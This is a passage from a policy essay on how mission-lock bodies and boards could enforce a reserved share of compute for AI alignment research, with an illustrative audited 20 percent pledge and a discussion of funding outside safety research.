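A separate fund takes the money out of the company's budget. The leading developers and some philanthropists set up one such fund, the AI Safety Fund, in late 2023 to support outside research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts its size at more than $10 million and lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the contributors. No research manager can take such money back at a quarterly review, but a fund can pay only for what others are willing to provide.

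Receiving audited figures helps, although it is not strictly a budget power because the body that gets them cannot change them. In the earlier base case, directors who were only 60 percent sure that a shortfall existed would tolerate 25 points, against 15 if they were certain. An audit that removed the doubt would therefore cut the tolerated shortfall by 10 points. Directors would still tolerate losing 15 of a promised 20 points, so audited figures alone would not protect the programme. But a reserved share can't work without them, because nobody could tell whether the lab had delivered it.

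### What law professors have proposed and what the labs have adopted

Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, argue that states should amend their corporate law to require every AI startup to have an AI safety committee on its board. Its three members would all be independent directors and experts in AI safety. Because the venture capital community is small, Fan and Nguyen suggest that its trade association keep an up-to-date public list of willing candidates. They accept that the rule would take money from startups that need it to build models, but think the danger justifies the expense.

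The proposed committee is modeled on the audit committee of a listed company and would be responsible for safety audits and "superalignment". An audit committee checks a company's figures but doesn't decide what each project gets. A safety committee of this kind would therefore be closest to a body that receives audited figures, though its members would understand them better than most directors do now. For example, neither member of Anthropic's safety and risk committee has a background in AI research.

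Neither OpenAI's memorandum with California nor the published terms of Anthropic's Trust reserves any compute for alignment research. Not For Private Gain notes that the agreement under which OpenAI supplies its Foundation with staff and resources is not public, so outsiders can't rule out a private commitment at OpenAI. The company's closest public commitment was its voluntary 20 percent compute pledge in 2023.

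### The 20 percent pledge as an enforceable term

The table shows how a lab could have written the pledge so that an outsider could check it and a mission-lock body could enforce it. The details are illustrative, and the two sides might reasonably bargain over every row.

| Term | Rewritten pledge | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Base | All AI chips the company owns, rents or controls, including those that serve customers, measured again each quarter | A share that shrinks as the company grows |
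| Period | 20 percent in every quarter, with no credit for promises about later ones | Leaving most of the compute to the final year |
| Unit | Standard chip-hours, in which slower chips count for less | Meeting the pledge with the oldest cluster |
| Qualifying work | Research on controlling systems more capable than the lab's best current model, provided that no release planned for the next 12 months depends on it | Counting product filters and pre-release tests |
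| Certifier | Three outside researchers with no financial stake in the lab, chosen by the mission-lock body, and auditors who read the usage logs | Managers certifying their own figures |
| Shortfall of up to 1 point | The lab repays the hours next quarter | Disputes over rounding |
| Shortfall of 1 to 3 points | The lab publishes the figure and repays the hours plus 10 percent | Small, repeated cuts |
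| Shortfall above 3 points | The lab publishes the figure, and chips move to the programme automatically until it has recovered the hours plus 25 percent | A large diversion before a launch |

The two sides would probably argue most about which chips count toward the total from which the share is calculated. A company would prefer to leave out the chips that serve customers, and if these make up 60 percent of the total, a fifth of the remainder is only 8 percent of the whole. The company could also reduce the value of the share by filling it with hours on chips that other teams may take back at any time. A team can't plan a long experiment around those chips, so the term might count interruptible hours at half their value.

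Project leads would have to describe their work to the outside researchers before getting the chips. Otherwise, a lab that had done too little alignment research by the last week of a quarter could make up the difference by counting finished projects that sounded like alignment research.

The directors would not vote on the consequences, because a vote would bring back the commitment problem. They would again have to decide whether a confrontation was worth having. Since the lab would have to repay more hours than the programme had lost, a chief executive would gain nothing by borrowing the programme's chips for a launch and returning them afterwards. For the largest shortfalls, the software that assigns jobs to chips would give the programme priority until it had recovered its hours.

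The term would also need legal force, which a blog post is unlikely to provide. A lab could write it into its charter, a contract with its mission-lock body or an agreement with state officials. OpenAI's restructuring shows that an agreement with state officials is feasible. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained from the company. Another provision lets the attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, and an official would need experts to check a compute figure.

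### One quarter under the rewritten pledge

Suppose a lab has 1 billion standard chip-hours available in one quarter and must give a fifth of them, 200 million, to alignment research. These figures are invented.

| Item | Million standard chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Owed to alignment research | 200 |
| Reported by the lab | 190 |
| Correction for slow chips | −30 |
| Correction for work that does not qualify | −40 |
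| Certified | 120 |
| Shortfall | 80 |

According to the lab's own report, it missed the target by one percentage point. The auditors find in the logs that 60 million of the reported hours ran on an old cluster at half the standard speed, so those hours count as 30 million. The outside researchers reject another 40 million hours because they were used to test a model due for release the following month. The certified total is 12 percent of the lab's compute, 8 points below the target.

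The lab must publish that figure and give the programme 100 million extra hours, the missing 80 million plus 25 percent. If the lab's capacity grows to 1,200 million hours in the next quarter, the programme's normal share will be 240 million, and the extra hours would raise this to 340 million, or 28 percent of all compute. That may be more than its researchers can use well. A ceiling of 25 percent would give them 300 million hours and defer the other 40 million to the following quarter.

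A board that could only dismiss its chief executive would not have acted on the 8 points, because in the base case it tolerates 15. Under the rewritten pledge, the chief executive keeps his job and the chips start to move as soon as the certifiers sign the figure.

The arrangement depends on accurate logs. A company that runs its own scheduling software can mislabel a job, and auditors who see only the reports it exports might never notice. The auditors would need to be able to read the live system and question the engineers who maintain it.

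### Objections to a reserved share

Managers would have a reason to relabel product work as alignment research. OpenAI's executives did something similar in 2024 when they described the 20 percent as a commitment to safety across the whole company. The rule about releases in the next 12 months excludes the clearest cases, but much good alignment research also improves products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, would have been hard to classify in its early years. The certifiers could count such work at half, but they would still miss some relabelling. If a quarter of the work they approved was really product work, alignment research would get 15 percent of the compute, far more than the 1 to 2 percent that people close to the Superalignment team described.

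Part-time overseers can't evaluate frontier research, and many trustees have no training in it. But certifying a project only requires deciding whether it is the right kind of research, which is easier than judging its quality. Certifiers also don't have to check every project. If 60 projects claim part of the reserve and 12 are mislabelled, a panel that checks ten at random has about a 91 percent chance of catching at least one. Directors already oversee accounts this way. As Fan and Nguyen explain, an audit committee includes a financial expert and reviews the company's statements with its managers and auditors. The trustees would still have to choose competent certifiers, and a trust with nobody from alignment research might choose badly.

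A fixed share can also waste compute. The Superalignment team expected to need most of its compute late in its four years, and a rule that forced it to use its full one-fifth share from the first quarter would have led it to run some poor experiments. The head of the programme could lend other projects the compute hours that the team can't use, and the lab would have to return them later. Only the head should be able to approve a loan, since managers could otherwise call any diversion a loan.

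The loss of speed is harder to avoid. If a lab raises alignment's share from 5 to 20 percent, the compute for everything else falls from 95 to 80 percent of the total. If the lab's compute doubles every year, its other work would run about three months behind where it would otherwise have been, but the gap would not widen. Three months may decide who releases a model first, and trustees who believe their lab is more careful than its rivals might think the delay makes the world less safe.

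Investors might refuse to fund a company that has promised a fifth of its chips to work with no revenue, but they might well just pay less for its shares. They are used to having power over budgets themselves. Fan and Nguyen describe how venture investors usually take board seats, which give them influence over a startup's budget and over hiring and dismissing its senior managers. A known 20 percent commitment is also easier to price than a release gate, which can stop the company's income without warning.

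A mission-lock body has the most bargaining power when the company needs its consent. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. If that sale requires a change that the Foundation must approve in writing, such as a new class of shares with the right to vote on directors, the Foundation could ask for a reserved share of compute in return. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so largely the same people would be on both sides of the negotiation.

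The hardest objection is that reserving a share does not settle which research is worth doing. The rewritten pledge favours long-term research, because its 12-month rule excludes much of the monitoring and testing that a chief executive like Rivera would prefer. If she is right that AI systems will surpass people within two years, the rule commits a fifth of the lab's chips to research that will arrive too late. But without the rule, she could meet the whole pledge with short-term work, and long-term research might get almost nothing.

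Trustees could hedge by dividing the reserve between two programme heads who disagree about timing, and by reviewing the definition every two years. Choosing the proportions would still mean taking a position on a scientific dispute. The reserve lets trustees take that position once, in public and with time to get advice, instead of leaving the decision to whoever is short of chips in a given quarter.

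### Paying for research outside the company

A mission-lock body with its own money could avoid most of these disputes by funding researchers elsewhere. The OpenAI Foundation is the obvious candidate. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, which valued its stake in the company at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. The Foundation had started that year with about $14 million on hand.

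The OpenAI Foundation's early spending had little to do with AI safety. It gave away about $41 million in 2025, and its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* lists $40.5 million in awards to 208 community organisations that December. By early December 2026, the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's summary of New York Times reporting.

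Safety research gets an unknown part of this. In June 2026 Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who leads the Foundation's work on what it calls AI resilience, announced that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. His *Resilience in the age of AI* divides the programme into defences against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people, but gives no amounts for each. If the money were split equally, model safety would get about $33 million, roughly a thirtieth of what the compute promised in 2023 may have been worth.

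Other causes have received similar sums. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists 163 local nonprofits that will share $50 million. Zaremba also mentions $25 billion for AI resilience and life sciences "in the years ahead", but doesn't give a date or say how the money will be divided between the two.

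The Foundation could afford to spend much more. Not For Private Gain observes that the Foundation's plan to spend at least $1 billion in a year came to less than 1 percent of its stake, then worth close to $200 billion, while a private foundation would have to distribute 5 percent. The Foundation is not legally a private foundation, and most of its wealth is in shares of one company that has not yet gone public. Even so, $1 billion is about the reported value of the compute that OpenAI promised to alignment research, so the Foundation could probably rent that much compute for outside researchers if it made nothing else a priority for a year.

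Those researchers would still lack access to a company's unreleased models, the records of how it trained them, and the chance to change that training and see what happens, because none of these is for sale. OpenAI says that frontier labs are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, and that independent researchers often find such work difficult. A grant can pay for a scientist's salary and a computing cluster, but the company decides whether the scientist may run experiments on its unreleased models.

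OpenAI has given outsiders limited access. *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (Waters, 2026) describes a six-month programme that gives outsiders stipends, technical support and access to the company's models. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot in which four organisations that study or test AI models (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would assess its systems on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on the scope of the work, conversations with employees and when the assessors may publish. Altman had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

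The access an outside group gets through a company's pilot could be very useful for finding faults in current models, but it is a poor basis for a ten-year research programme because the company sets the terms and can change them when the pilot ends. A group that depends on the company's permission may also hesitate to publish findings that embarrass the company.

Outside funding suits work that doesn't need an unreleased model, including much of the theory that labs are tempted to cut. In February 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to Gend's *OpenAI Funds Research*. A theorist with a five-year grant is safe from the quarterly reviews that worked against the Superalignment team, and is free to conclude that the company's approach is wrong. OpenAI makes part of this argument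 too, saying that independent research can open up new directions.

Unlike every other funder, the Foundation has the right to ask the company for the models, tools and staff it reasonably requires. If that right extends to the scientists it funds, the Foundation could give them access that their grants cannot buy. Whether they would get it depends on the unpublished support agreement, and on whether the Foundation directors who also sit on the company's board would insist on it.
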